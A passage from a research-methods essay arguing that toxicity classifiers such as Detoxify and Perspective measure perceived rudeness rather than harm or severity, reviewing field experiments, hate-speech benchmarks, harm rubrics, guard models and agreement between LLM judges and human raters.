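| Retraining without notice | No, if researchers record the version they used |
| Undocumented cut-off after 501 characters | No, its 512-token limit is in the public settings |
| Closure at the end of 2026 | No, downloaded copies will keep working |

Because Detoxify is open, other people can rerun it and look for its mistakes, which makes it a better scientific instrument. They need to know which model the researchers used, since "Women are not as smart as men" scored 0.91 in Unitary's launch post but 0.63 in a later study that mainly used the *original* model. Even when researchers document the model fully, its score estimates how likely people are to call a text toxic, not how harmful the text is. Researchers could retrain it to estimate harm, but they would need a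 large set of texts that people had labelled for harm.

### Harms outside the definition

A text can do serious damage without being rude to anyone:

- *False medical advice.* A friendly article tells people with diabetes to replace their insulin with herbal tea.
- *Fraud.* A polite letter, apparently from a bank, asks a customer to confirm their password.
- *Dangerous instructions.* A calm, well-organised guide explains how to contaminate a water supply.
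- *Manipulation.* A series of affectionate messages persuades a lonely person to stop talking to their family.
- *Leaked personal data.* A neutral sentence gives a stalking victim's new address and the time they leave for work.

Detoxify has little reason to score any of these highly, because the raters whose votes it learned from were judging rudeness rather than harm. Most of these texts would have been rare on Wikipedia talk pages and under news articles. If a courteous scam letter did appear, a rater following the instructions would probably have chosen "Not Toxic", teaching the network that letters like this should score low. The language model underneath Detoxify may well have learned something about scams from its earlier training, but the labels gave it no reason to use that knowledge in the toxicity score. (Some dangerous texts will still score high because they contain violent or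 obscene words.)

Even Korbak and colleagues counted leaked personal information with a separate tool, rather than treating Detoxify's score as a measure of everything harmful.

Harmful advice can also look helpful to everyone except an expert. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) studied the guidance available to people whose abusers use technology to stalk or control them. Changing a password or removing a tracking app is normally good advice, but in these cases it can alert the abuser, destroy evidence or provoke violence. The researchers took 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking and collected answers from web pages, Reddit threads and AI chatbots. In the sample they checked by hand for accuracy, 17.3% of web pages, 13.3% of Reddit threads and 19.6% of chatbot responses contained damaging guidance.

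Tabassum and colleagues treated toxicity as a separate problem and measured it only on Reddit, where more than 20% of the questions drew at least one toxic comment. They don't report how a toxicity classifier would score the damaging advice, so their percentages don't estimate what Detoxify misses. But a classifier trained on rude comments seems unlikely to flag "reset your phone and change all your passwords".

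### Reader, use and reach

The harm a text does also depends on things outside the text. Rauh and colleagues define harm as the real-world effect on people that an evaluation is trying to approximate. They distinguish four possible victims: the reader, the people the text describes, the person who appears to have written it, and society at large. Jigsaw's definition is about readers, but in 14 of the 17 language-model benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues reviewed, the possible victims included the people described. For example, a false report that a named teacher has a criminal conviction could end the teacher's career even if it didn't make any reader leave a discussion.

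Harm also depends on how people use the text. A passage that is acceptable in a news summary may be inappropriate in a customer-service chat, and a developer building a toxicity classifier may want a model that can produce toxic examples. The number of people a text reaches can matter even more. If a scam letter goes to 100,000 people and one in 2,000 loses $500, it costs its victims $25,000. Detoxify gives the letter the same score if it never leaves a researcher's hard drive and costs nobody anything. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that on social media, how many people see hateful posts is arguably a better guide to harm than how many such posts there are.

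Neither a toxicity classifier nor a human expert can tell from the text alone how many people will receive it. But the expert can be told to assume a particular reader and use for the text, whereas Detoxify's assumptions come from comment sections and are fixed in its training labels.

Rauh and colleagues also separate harms that a single output can do from harms that appear only across many outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man may reinforce a stereotype. Averaging toxicity scores can't reveal this harm, because the average of thousands of scores near zero is also near zero. The argument that errors cancel out in large samples doesn't apply here, since the individual scores contain no signal of the stereotype.

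### Do the scores predict what happens to people?

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 742 people who installed a browser extension in the summer of 2022. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For 391 of them, chosen at random, it also hid every post, comment and reply with a toxicity score above 0.3 over the next six weeks. It scored English text with Detoxify's *original* model. The extension hid 7% of what these users would have seen, and the average toxicity score of the text they did see was 73% lower than in the control group.

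When the extension hid toxic comments, users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9%, and 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites where the extension hid nothing. If toxic comments drove people away, hiding them should have made people stay longer. An overall index of engagement also fell, by 0.054 standard deviations. This effect is small, and it was significant only at the 10% level under a more cautious calculation that allows for correlation between the same user's days.

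The result counts against the behavioural claim in Jigsaw's definition, though not decisively. Time on a site is an imperfect measure of participation, since people may keep reading an unpleasant argument after they stop contributing. But the users in the treatment group didn't clearly post or react more either.

Another result of the experiment is more favourable to toxicity scores. When people saw less toxicity, the average toxicity score of their own posts fell by about 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This suggests that Detoxify detects something that spreads from person to person, although the spread was itself measured with toxicity scores. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, which is much closer to harm. However, only about half of the participants took the well-being survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

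A much larger trial casts doubt on the spread. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports on 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. For half of them, the site hid posts and comments that Perspective scored at 0.70 or higher. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but the researchers found no significant change in how often people visited, how much they posted or how much offensive material they wrote.

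The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Nextdoor's members use their real names, the threshold was much higher, and there may have been little to hide. In an earlier trial on the same site, users saw only about two comments a month that other members had reported as hurtful or harmful. Still, neither study found that hiding high-scoring text brings people back into the discussion.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment that comes closer to testing whether a higher score means a worse experience. About 4,000 people copied out a social media post and then named the lowest payment they would accept to copy out 100 more. One group saw a post declaring hatred of Black people, which Perspective scored at 0.80, and another saw the same post with Mondays as the target. A third group saw a profane insult that scored 0.98, and a fourth saw a mild version of it. People asked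 for $0.62 more after copying the hateful post than after copying its harmless version, but the difference between the profane insult and its mild version was $0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

So the post with the lower score seems to have bothered people more. The payments alone are weak evidence for this, because the difference between the two effects is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the effect of the hateful post was no longer significant when the researchers left out their pilot participants. The entertainment ratings are stronger evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the posts they had copied at 24 on average if they saw the hateful post and 35 if they saw its harmless version. The profane insult had the opposite effect, raising the average from 34 to 39. With around 900 people in each group, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. However, this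 comparison covers only one hateful post and one profane insult.

### Incivility and hate speech

Many researchers use toxicity scores to measure related concepts rather than harm in general. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), for example, uses a toxicity score as one of two measures of civility and describes both as proxies, or stand-ins for civility itself. Hartmann and colleagues have no great objection to proxies that researchers acknowledge. They worry more about researchers who use toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech, political incivility or AI safety without mentioning the difference.

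The difference can be large even for incivility, which sounds almost like a synonym for rudeness. As Hartmann and colleagues report, Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility in *Incivility or Invalidity?*. They tried every threshold, and the best F1 they could get was 0.33. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, with recall *R*, the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags:

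$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a classifier caught every uncivil tweet at a threshold where its F1 was 0.33, its precision would be only about 0.2, so about four in five of the tweets it flagged would be civil. How bad this is depends on how common incivility is. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also give an F1 of 0.33.

The results for television news are similar. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found a correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings of incivility of 0.51 for short segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Perspective also wrongly rated PBS, the American public broadcaster, as significantly more uncivil than the cable channel MSNBC. This error was in a comparison between groups, for which defenders of toxicity scores say the scores are accurate.

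Hate speech is a harder test. Tonneau and colleagues took 240,000 random tweets from one day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one as hateful, offensive or neutral. Hateful tweets attacked or threatened someone because of a characteristic such as race or gender. Offensive tweets could contain insults, threats or swearing, but did not target anyone because of such a characteristic. The researchers then ranked the tweets by the scores of several classifiers, including Perspective's score for identity attacks.

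The rankings were measured by average precision, which is calculated by going down the list from the highest score, noting the share of hateful tweets so far at each hateful one, and averaging those shares. Across classifiers, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on artificial test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets. One reason was that the classifiers also gave high scores to tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets on average, and in five of the twelve samples they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top. The classifiers were meant to detect hatred, so a general toxicity score would probably be worse at distinguishing it from rudeness.

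Perspective's ranking was still much better than chance. Only 0.5% of the American tweets were hateful, so a random order would have an average precision of about 0.5%. Perspective reached 12.3%, roughly 25 times as high. It concentrated hate speech near the top of the list, but most of the tweets it put there weren't hateful.

### Abuse is a harm too

Defenders of toxicity scores can accept most of this criticism and reply that abuse is itself a harm. Threats and racist harassment frighten people, damage their mental health and push them out of public life. A score that detects such text therefore measures one kind of harm, even if it misses fraud and bad medical advice.

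There is decent evidence that Perspective does detect toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. In the survey experiment, the researchers asked some participants whether they had seen a toxic post, using almost the same definition as Jigsaw's raters. 94% of those who saw the hateful post and 93% of those who saw the profane one said yes, compared with 7% and 24% of those who saw the respective milder versions. Ordinary readers seem to recognise toxicity in clear cases, and Perspective's scores separated the same posts. Perspective also did better than the open-source hate-speech classifiers in most of the languages that Tonneau and colleagues tested. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their critique may underrate the situations where Perspective worked well. They also point out that its faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be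 no better.

A toxicity score is therefore a reasonable first measure of abuse. People can use it to find likely examples to check, or to show that one large set of comments is much more hostile than another. It is less reliable for judging which of two abusive texts hurts people more, as the hateful and profane posts suggest.

A researcher with a collection of harmful documents could sort them by type first and use Detoxify only for the insults and threats. If all the documents were ranked together by Detoxify score, the polite ones would appear mildest, even though they may include the most dangerous texts.

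## The case for scoring harm directly with written criteria and language-model judges

Researchers can also address these problems by scoring harm directly instead of using toxicity as a proxy. They first write criteria for what counts as harm, and then a person, a classifier trained for the task, or a language-model judge rates each text against them. A language-model judge is a language model prompted with the criteria.

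The main objection to scoring harm directly used to be its cost. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators labelled about 25 texts an hour from scratch, and about 90 when they corrected labels suggested by a language model. At those rates, the researcher with ten thousand harmful documents would have to pay for 400 hours of work from scratch, or about 110 with suggested labels. In *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, rated 100,000 passages in about three and a half hours on one graphics card. At that rate, ten thousand documents of similar length would take about 20 minutes. Toxicity classifiers are still far cheaper for billions of words, but cost is no longer a good reason to choose one for a collection of this size.

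### A short rubric and two texts

A rubric is a list of criteria for each score. A simple one for harm might tell raters to assume that the text reaches the people it seems meant for and that some of them act on it, and then give five levels:

| Score | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 0 | No realistic harm. This includes swearing that attacks nobody, and neutral reports on harmful subjects |
| 1 | Could upset or embarrass someone for a short time |
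| 2 | Could do someone real but recoverable damage, such as a small financial loss |
| 3 | Could cause someone serious injury, lasting distress or a large loss |
| 4 | Could kill someone, or do serious damage to many people |

The friendly article that tells people with diabetes to replace their insulin with herbal tea contains no insults or swearing, but it scores 4 because people who depend on insulin can die without it. A message to a friend that says "I'm such an idiot. This stupid bloody printer has eaten my essay again" scores 0 because nobody is worse off for reading it. Detoxify would probably give the message the higher score.

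The rubric works only if the rater knows what happens to people who stop taking insulin. A judge without that knowledge could follow the instructions perfectly and still give the article a 0. Scores therefore depend on the person or model doing the rating, even when written criteria give every rater the same question.

Writing a rubric also means making decisions that a toxicity score leaves hidden. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) wrote severity levels from 0 to 4 for 11 harmful topics, with help from ethics specialists. Answers to "how to build a bomb", for example, range from a refusal, through a general outline of the process, to a step-by-step guide with links for buying materials. They considered seven features of a text, such as whether it discusses, explains or encourages something harmful, and whether it affects one person or a whole group, which they count as worse.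 Researchers who disagree with that decision can see it and change it.

However, levels written separately for each topic may not match across topics. Yin and colleagues' list includes both profanity and weapons, and level 3 profanity may not do as much damage as level 3 weapons advice. To rank insults, scams and poison recipes together, a researcher needs a single scale based on consequences, like the one above.

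### Classifiers that learn from written criteria

Unlike Detoxify, a purpose-built classifier learns from labels about harm, and it can take almost as little compute to run. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called HarmFormer, built to filter web pages. It labels each page Safe, Topical or Toxic in five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. "Toxic" here means harmful rather than rude, so a calm guide to financial fraud counts as Toxic. A Topical page, such as an article on why some people believe the Earth is flat, deals with a harmful subject without promoting it.

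The middle class, Topical, matters because such pages are common. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 10.6% of pages in FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models, are Topical and 3.9% are Toxic. A filter that removed both because it couldn't distinguish them would discard nearly three useful pages for every harmful one.

Mendu and colleagues used a long prompt to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, label web pages. They first tested the prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.83 for the Toxic class, while Perspective reached 0.63 and missed about half of the harmful pages. The team then trained HarmFormer on about 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled. HarmFormer reads up to 1,024 tokens, twice Detoxify's limit.

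HarmFormer's overall F1 for the Toxic class is 0.85, but the figure varies a lot by category:

| Category | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.91 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.76 |
| Ideological harm | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 0.51 |

Most of the false alarms were pages that reported hateful statements or violence without endorsing them. The distinction between Topical and Toxic is therefore least reliable for hate and violence, which are arguably the categories where it matters most for filtering.

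GPT-4o labelled the test pages too, so HarmFormer's score of 0.85 measures how well it matches GPT-4o's labels, including the mistaken ones. On a separate test set published by OpenAI, the GPT-4o prompt scored 0.80, HarmFormer 0.73 and Perspective 0.66. HarmFormer is still a clear improvement on Perspective, but a smaller one than the 0.85 suggests.

Arnett and colleagues used levels of severity instead. They wanted to filter old books and newspapers, many of them scanned, for use as training data. An existing toxicity classifier did badly on this material. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters or with words like "fear" and "army". In one newspaper collection, "bitch" always referred to a female animal.

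Each passage in the Toxic Commons dataset has a score from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: discrimination by race or origin, by gender or sexuality, by religion, and by disability, plus violence. A passage that objectively mentions stereotypes or violence gets a 0, and one that openly promotes hatred or calls for violence gets a 3. Human annotators ignored slurs and offensive terms so that their scores would reflect what a passage expressed rather than its vocabulary. Llama 3.1 then rated the dataset's two million passages. Celadon, a small classifier trained on about a third of them, is over 40 times faster than Llama.

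The human evidence for this approach is limited. Arnett and colleagues chose the model and refined its prompt by comparing its ratings with human ones on just 15 passages. If a model agreed with people on 80% of 15 passages, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, too large to separate a good judge from a mediocre one. Celadon's headline accuracy also makes it look better than it is. Its accuracy for disability is 98.5%, but about 98% of the passages score 0 on that dimension, so a program that always answered 0 would do nearly as well. Accuracy weighted to allow for this imbalance ranges from 70% to 75% across the five dimensions.

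A more basic problem is how the pipeline combines the scores. It adds up the five dimensions and labels a passage "toxic content" only if the total is 7 or more. Each dimension has a maximum of 3, so a passage must score on at least three dimensions to reach 7. A call to murder everyone of a certain religion could get the maximum for both religion and violence and still be classed as "mild toxicity" with a total of 6. The highest single score would be a better guide to severity than the sum, which also depends on how many kinds of harm a passage contains.

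### Guard models that take the criteria as input

HarmFormer and Celadon need retraining whenever the definition of harm changes. Guard models, which are language models trained to screen the inputs and outputs of other AI systems, can often take the definition as input along with the text. According to *OwlSight* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard all accept custom criteria. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard keeps using its fixed safety categories even when a user puts a different policy in the prompt, so researchers should check that their guard model applies the criteria they give it.

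Some newer guard models are built to judge text against written rules. *DynaGuard* (2025) tests its model on rules absent from its training data. *Jev-Guard* (2026) selects the relevant policy from an editable tree, then classifies the text against it. It classified safety correctly in 93.7% of 7,033 cases, and the two steps together took about a quarter of a second per case.

A model that accepts a written policy may still not follow it closely, though. When Mendu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 written descriptions of the categories in OpenAI's test set, its F1 rose only from 0.66 to 0.68. Adding two examples per category brought it to 0.70.

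Ding and colleagues tested this more systematically with FlexBench, a set of 4,000 prompts and responses that people had sorted into five levels from benign to extreme. The strict policy treated everything above benign as unsafe, while the loose policy treated only the top two levels as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% between the strict and loose policies, even though the researchers chose a separate threshold for each policy. GPT-5 had the relevant criteria in its prompt and still lost more than 8% between its best and worst policies.

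Some of this drop probably comes from the metric. Half of the FlexBench texts are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall when the target becomes rarer. A classifier that caught 85% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones under both policies would see its F1 fall from 0.85 to about 0.74. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will separate safe from unsafe text exactly where the policy does.

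Most guard models answer "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is a poor basis for ranking texts by harm, because Yin and colleagues found that it is only weakly correlated with how severe a response is. Researchers should ask for a severity level explicitly, or use a model trained to give one. Ding and colleagues' model, FlexGuard, returns a score from 0 to 100, in which each band of 20 points corresponds to one of the five levels.

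### How well judges agree with people

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, tested judges on a task much like the researcher's. They gave three small language models 984 prompts that tend to provoke harmful replies. Seventeen pairs of students ranked the three replies to each prompt by harm and gave harmless ones a 0. The written criteria covered discrimination, offensive content, encouragement of violence or crime, leaked personal information and encouragement of bullying. They left out misinformation because judging it takes outside knowledge. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024, ranked the same replies by the same criteria.

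The researchers compared rankings with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far two lists share the same top item, the same top two and so on. Claude scored 0.60 against the students, GPT-4o 0.57 and Llama 0.53. These numbers are hard to interpret alone, since two random orderings of three items would average 0.67 if every depth counted equally. (Many of the lists were shorter because harmless replies got a 0, so the real chance level was different.)

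The models' rankings agreed more with each other than with the students', with scores between 0.70 and 0.79 for pairs of models. But people's rankings also differed a good deal. Two of the researchers ranked the replies to 85 of the prompts and scored 0.66 against the students, while Claude scored 0.67 on the same prompts. Claude therefore matched the students about as well as the experts did, which makes the paper's subtitle, "We are Not There Yet", seem slightly harsh for the best judge. Claude's agreement with the two researchers was lower, at 0.57.

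The judges also rated fewer replies as harmful than people did. For one question about how to rob someone, Llama gave its highest rating to a reply that only described the setting for a robbery, ranking it above one that explained how to approach the victim.

Newer judges have done better, at least on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six people decided whether replies committed specific violations described in writing. In *DART* (2026), the question was whether a model's output had drifted towards harm. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and three people rated the severity of harmful reasoning and answers from 1 to 5.

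| Work | What they rated | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Violation, yes or no | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.76 |
| *DART* | Drift towards harm, yes or no | κ = 0.66 | κ = 0.72 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Severity of reasoning, 1 to 5 | 84.7% identical | 80.9% identical |

These checks used only 80 to 200 texts each, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little. The checks suggest that a recent judge can roughly stand in for one more human rater. Choosing an exact level of severity is harder than making a yes/no decision. In *DART*, the judge chose the same level as people 68.6% of the time and came within one level 92.2% of the time. Sorting texts into a few broad bands is therefore safer than ranking them finely.

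Judges do worse on some subjects, and percentages can hide it. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge looked for harmful replies in 100 counselling dialogues and agreed with human annotators on 78% to 87% of them, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39. The formula shows how both can be true. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

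Suppose the judge and the person each call 88% of dialogues harmful. They would agree on about 79% by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 87% would give a κ of only 0.38. High percentage agreement on a lopsided sample may therefore be weak evidence that the judge's ratings match the person's.

Agreement with human raters is also limited evidence that a judge scores harm correctly, because the raters were themselves guessing what damage a text might do. They may miss the same harms as the judge, especially in technical or medical advice. If the documents contain such advice, the judge's scores should be compared with those of experts in the subject.

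### Mistakes that judges share

Taking a majority vote among several judges can improve accuracy considerably if the judges make unrelated mistakes. If 15 such judges were each right 65% of the time, the majority would be right about 89% of the time. But language models learn from similar text and tend to make similar mistakes, as the high overlap between Atil and colleagues' judges suggests, so voting probably improves their accuracy less.

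In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) had between 11 and 20 fairly small language models rate texts in 12 public datasets. On one of these, Civil Comments, the models' majority vote matched the human toxicity labels 69.1% of the time, and averaging their scores did no better. The researchers then used correlations between the models' scores to separate a common signal of quality from other shared influences, such as a preference for longer answers. This raised accuracy to 77.8% without using any human labels.

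On a dataset about which of two answers is safer, an older way of weighting raters did slightly better than the correction. The correction also has to assume which of the shared patterns is the real signal, and by default it picks the strongest. If every judge in a panel mistook politeness for safety, that mistake could be the strongest pattern. A small set of human ratings is a better way to identify the real signal.

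### The wording of the criteria and the code around the judge

A judge's score depends heavily on how the criteria are written. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had judges rate an online shop's chatbot for toxicity on a scale where 5 was best. They measured agreement with people by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, around 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance. The open model Qwen 3.5 9B had an α of −0.398 with a short rubric and 0.757 with the longer guideline that the human annotators had used. Llama 3.1 8B went from −0.539 to 0.644. Its α with the short rubric was low partly because it had read the scale backwards, and reversing those answers raised α to 0.391. A scale on which higher numbers mean more harm would probably avoid some of this confusion.

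A prompt that works with one model may also fail with another. Mendu and colleagues' prompt scored 0.83 with GPT-4o, the model they had tuned it for, but 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B.

Janusko and colleagues then trained the judges to rate more like the annotators. They put 32 adjustable vectors in front of each judge's input and tuned only those vectors, using 9,615 human-rated replies. After tuning, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the annotators more than two OpenAI models did, although the OpenAI models had only the short rubric. Its agreement fell to 0.619 on a different dataset of hateful statements.

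This kind of training makes a judge agree more closely with a particular set of annotators, whether or not they were rating harm. Here the guideline's top score was for replies that were "fully polite, respectful, and professional", so a perfectly trained judge could give full marks to a courteous reply that explained how to make a poison. Written criteria avoid the problem of measuring rudeness instead of harm only if they are specifically about harm.

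The code around a judge can affect scores as much as the judge does. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models with 30 prompts asking for insults, threats and other abuse. Its program searches each reply for ten phrases, including "I'm sorry", "harmful" and "inappropriate". If it finds one, it records a toxicity of 0.05 without calling the judge. Otherwise Claude Haiku, which is also one of the four models tested, rates the reply from 0 to 1. If the program can't find a number in Haiku's answer, it records 0.1. An insult such as "I'm sorry you were ever born" therefore gets 0.05, the same score as a polite refusal.

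All four models refused every prompt, yet their average scores ranged from 0.050 for Claude Haiku to 0.085 for Mistral 7B. The program gave exactly 0.05 to every refusal it recognised, so the differences must come from replies that its list of phrases missed, although Srikantha and colleagues attribute them to how firmly each model refused. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 averaged 0.060, which is what a model would get if 24 replies received the automatic 0.05 and the other six received the default of 0.1. The ranking may therefore reflect little more than which refusal phrases the list included.

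### Sending only the doubtful texts to a judge

Some pipelines combine the two approaches to save money. CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the judge only for texts that Detoxify scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

This works well if Detoxify's mistakes fall in the middle of its range, as they might for a mildly sarcastic comment. But Detoxify often scores polite, harmful text near 0 and rude, harmless text near 1. The gate would probably accept the article about herbal tea and reject Unitary's sentence about a "stupid essay". A better judge wouldn't help, because it would never receive either text. If 60% of the harmful documents in a collection scored below 0.1, the gate would miss at least 60% of them even with a perfect judge.

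Moving the thresholds reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal and social-science text, so that fewer harmless discussions of sensitive subjects go to the judge. This saves money, but dangerous text written in a calm tone is also more likely to go unchecked.

A low-compute first stage makes more sense if it is trained using criteria about harm. Arnett and colleagues use Celadon this way and send the passages it flags to Llama for further evaluation. Celadon still misses some harmful passages, but it is trained to detect the same kinds of content as the judge.

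The judge should also score a random sample of the texts that passed the first stage, whatever that stage is. If a careful check of 300 such texts finds no harmful ones, the true rate is probably below 1%. A rate just under 1% could still leave almost 10,000 harmful documents in a collection of a million.

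## Does a higher toxicity score mean more serious harm?

Sorting documents by toxicity score and calling one end mild and the other severe treats the score as a measure of how bad the harm is. Detoxify's training doesn't directly support that reading, but it could still hold in practice if worse texts reliably got higher scores. It holds to some extent for openly hostile comments, especially when the scores are far apart. It fails for veiled threats and coded hatred, and near the top of the scale the order may have little to do with severity.

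### What a score of 0.5 could mean

Suppose that a text scores 0.5. People read that number in at least three ways:

- *Agreement among raters.* About half of the people who read the text would call it toxic.
- *The model's confidence.* The network can't tell whether the text is like the toxic comments it learned from.
- *Severity.* The text is moderately harmful, worse than one at 0.3 and not as bad as one at 0.9.

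Everyone who understands a new slur may agree that it is toxic, even though a classifier that wasn't trained on it gives it an intermediate score. Raters can also split evenly on whether a message is toxic when it puts someone's life in danger.

A model's score can differ greatly from raters' judgments. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) took 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 election, spread evenly across Perspective's range of scores, and had five trained annotators label each one. At a score of about 0.7, the estimated chance that a majority would call a tweet toxic was only 0.2. Recalibration can close this gap, but the score still doesn't measure severity. Vidgen and colleagues warn against assuming that a doubled score means the abuse is twice as strong.

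Averages can mislead in the same way. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, sorted misogynistic tweets by hand into explicit and implicit. Perspective's average score was 0.572 for the explicit tweets and 0.493 for the implicit ones. The implicit tweets' scores were spread almost evenly across the range, with more very low scores than very high ones. Perspective seems to have detected some of these tweets and missed others, so their average may not mean that they were moderately harmful or slightly milder than the explicit ones.

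### A perfect classifier with the wrong order

Of 100 people rating comments from a talk page, 95 might call "Only an idiot would put a comma there" toxic. Perhaps only 30 would say the same of "I know which bus your daughter takes home", because the other 70 don't know about the quarrel that led up to it and take it for small talk.

A classifier that predicted these shares perfectly would give the insult 0.95 and the threat 0.30. Ranking by score would therefore place the insult above the threat in severity, and with a threshold of 0.5, the threat wouldn't count as toxic. A more accurate classifier wouldn't fix this, because this one already makes no prediction errors. Hiring more raters would only make the estimates of those shares more precise.

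Some published scores rank an insult above a threat. Protecto's *Toxicity Score Examples*, a software vendor's documentation page, lists a score of 0.96 for "You're really dumb, aren't you?", 0.83 for an open threat to kill someone who repeats a mistake, and 0.49 for "Watch your back, or you'll be sorry." Few people would put the three sentences in that order of seriousness, but these are a vendor's illustrations and don't show how often such reversals happen.

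The human labels can have the same problem. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) cites a comment about "occultist blood suckers" in Jigsaw's data, which has an average toxicity label of 0.33. If each vote counts as 0 or 1, one rater in three called it toxic. The phrase echoes an old slander about Jews, and raters who didn't know the slander may have seen only an odd insult. A classifier trained on these labels would match them by giving the comment a low score.

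Reader agreement that a text is toxic often rises with the severity of the harm, and the exceptions are mostly texts whose harm some readers miss. A collection of crude abuse may contain few such texts, so ranking it by toxicity score could give roughly the right order of severity. A collection written by a capable language model may contain many, since such a model can threaten or demean people without using rude words.

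### Why scores crowd near 0 and 1

Most toxicity scores are very close to 0 or 1. Part of the reason is that most comments are easy to classify, and the sigmoid then squeezes large logits together. Majority voting adds to the crowding. Suppose that ten raters read each comment and the label is 1 if at least six of them object. The best possible score is then the chance of getting that majority:

| Raters in 100 who would object | Chance that at least six of ten object |
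|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.38 |
| 70 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 0.998 |
| 95 | 0.9999 |

Raising the share of raters who call a comment toxic from 50% to 70% raises the score by 0.47, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds only 0.03. Training on majority labels would also push the scores of the two talk page comments further apart, to about 0.05 for the threat and 0.9999 for the insult.

Labels that record the share of raters who called a comment toxic avoid this problem, but they can be coarse. 66% of the comments in Yue's news collection had exactly four raters, so their shares could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The shares also count "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" votes together, so a comment that all four raters object to gets a 1 whether they found it rude or hateful.

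Training pushes the scores outwards as well. For a comment with a label of 1 and a logit *z*, the cross-entropy penalty is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-z}\right)$$

For a comment labelled 1, the penalty keeps falling as the logit *z* rises, so the network can always reduce it slightly by raising *z*. A jibe and a death threat that are both labelled 1 have the same penalty curve, so the toxicity label doesn't train the network to score the threat higher. The network will probably raise *z* most for the comments that are easiest to recognise as toxic, such as those full of words that appear in many toxic comments and rarely in others. Among the highest-scoring texts, the order may therefore reflect how typical each text is of toxic comments, and a stock insult could outrank an unusual and much crueller attack.

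If a researcher has ten thousand harmful documents and the top tenth all score between 0.99 and 1, they would have little reason to split that tenth in half into "severe" and "very severe" groups. Sorting by logits would recover differences that rounding had hidden, but those differences might still not reflect how harmful the documents are.

### Two recent papers that read the score as severity

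Even people who know that a toxicity score represents likelihood can easily treat it as a measure of severity. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) tested language models on YouTube videos with six kinds of harm, including misinformation, clickbait and physical harm. They say that toxicity scores should be read as "perceived likelihood of offensive or harmful language", but in the next paragraph they list using the scores to "stratify evaluation by severity".

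The problem is limited because the researchers didn't use the scores to train their models or decide which videos were harmful. But if they broke down results by toxicity score, the top group would contain the videos with the rudest text. A method that did well on that group might still miss a politely described challenge that could kill a teenager.

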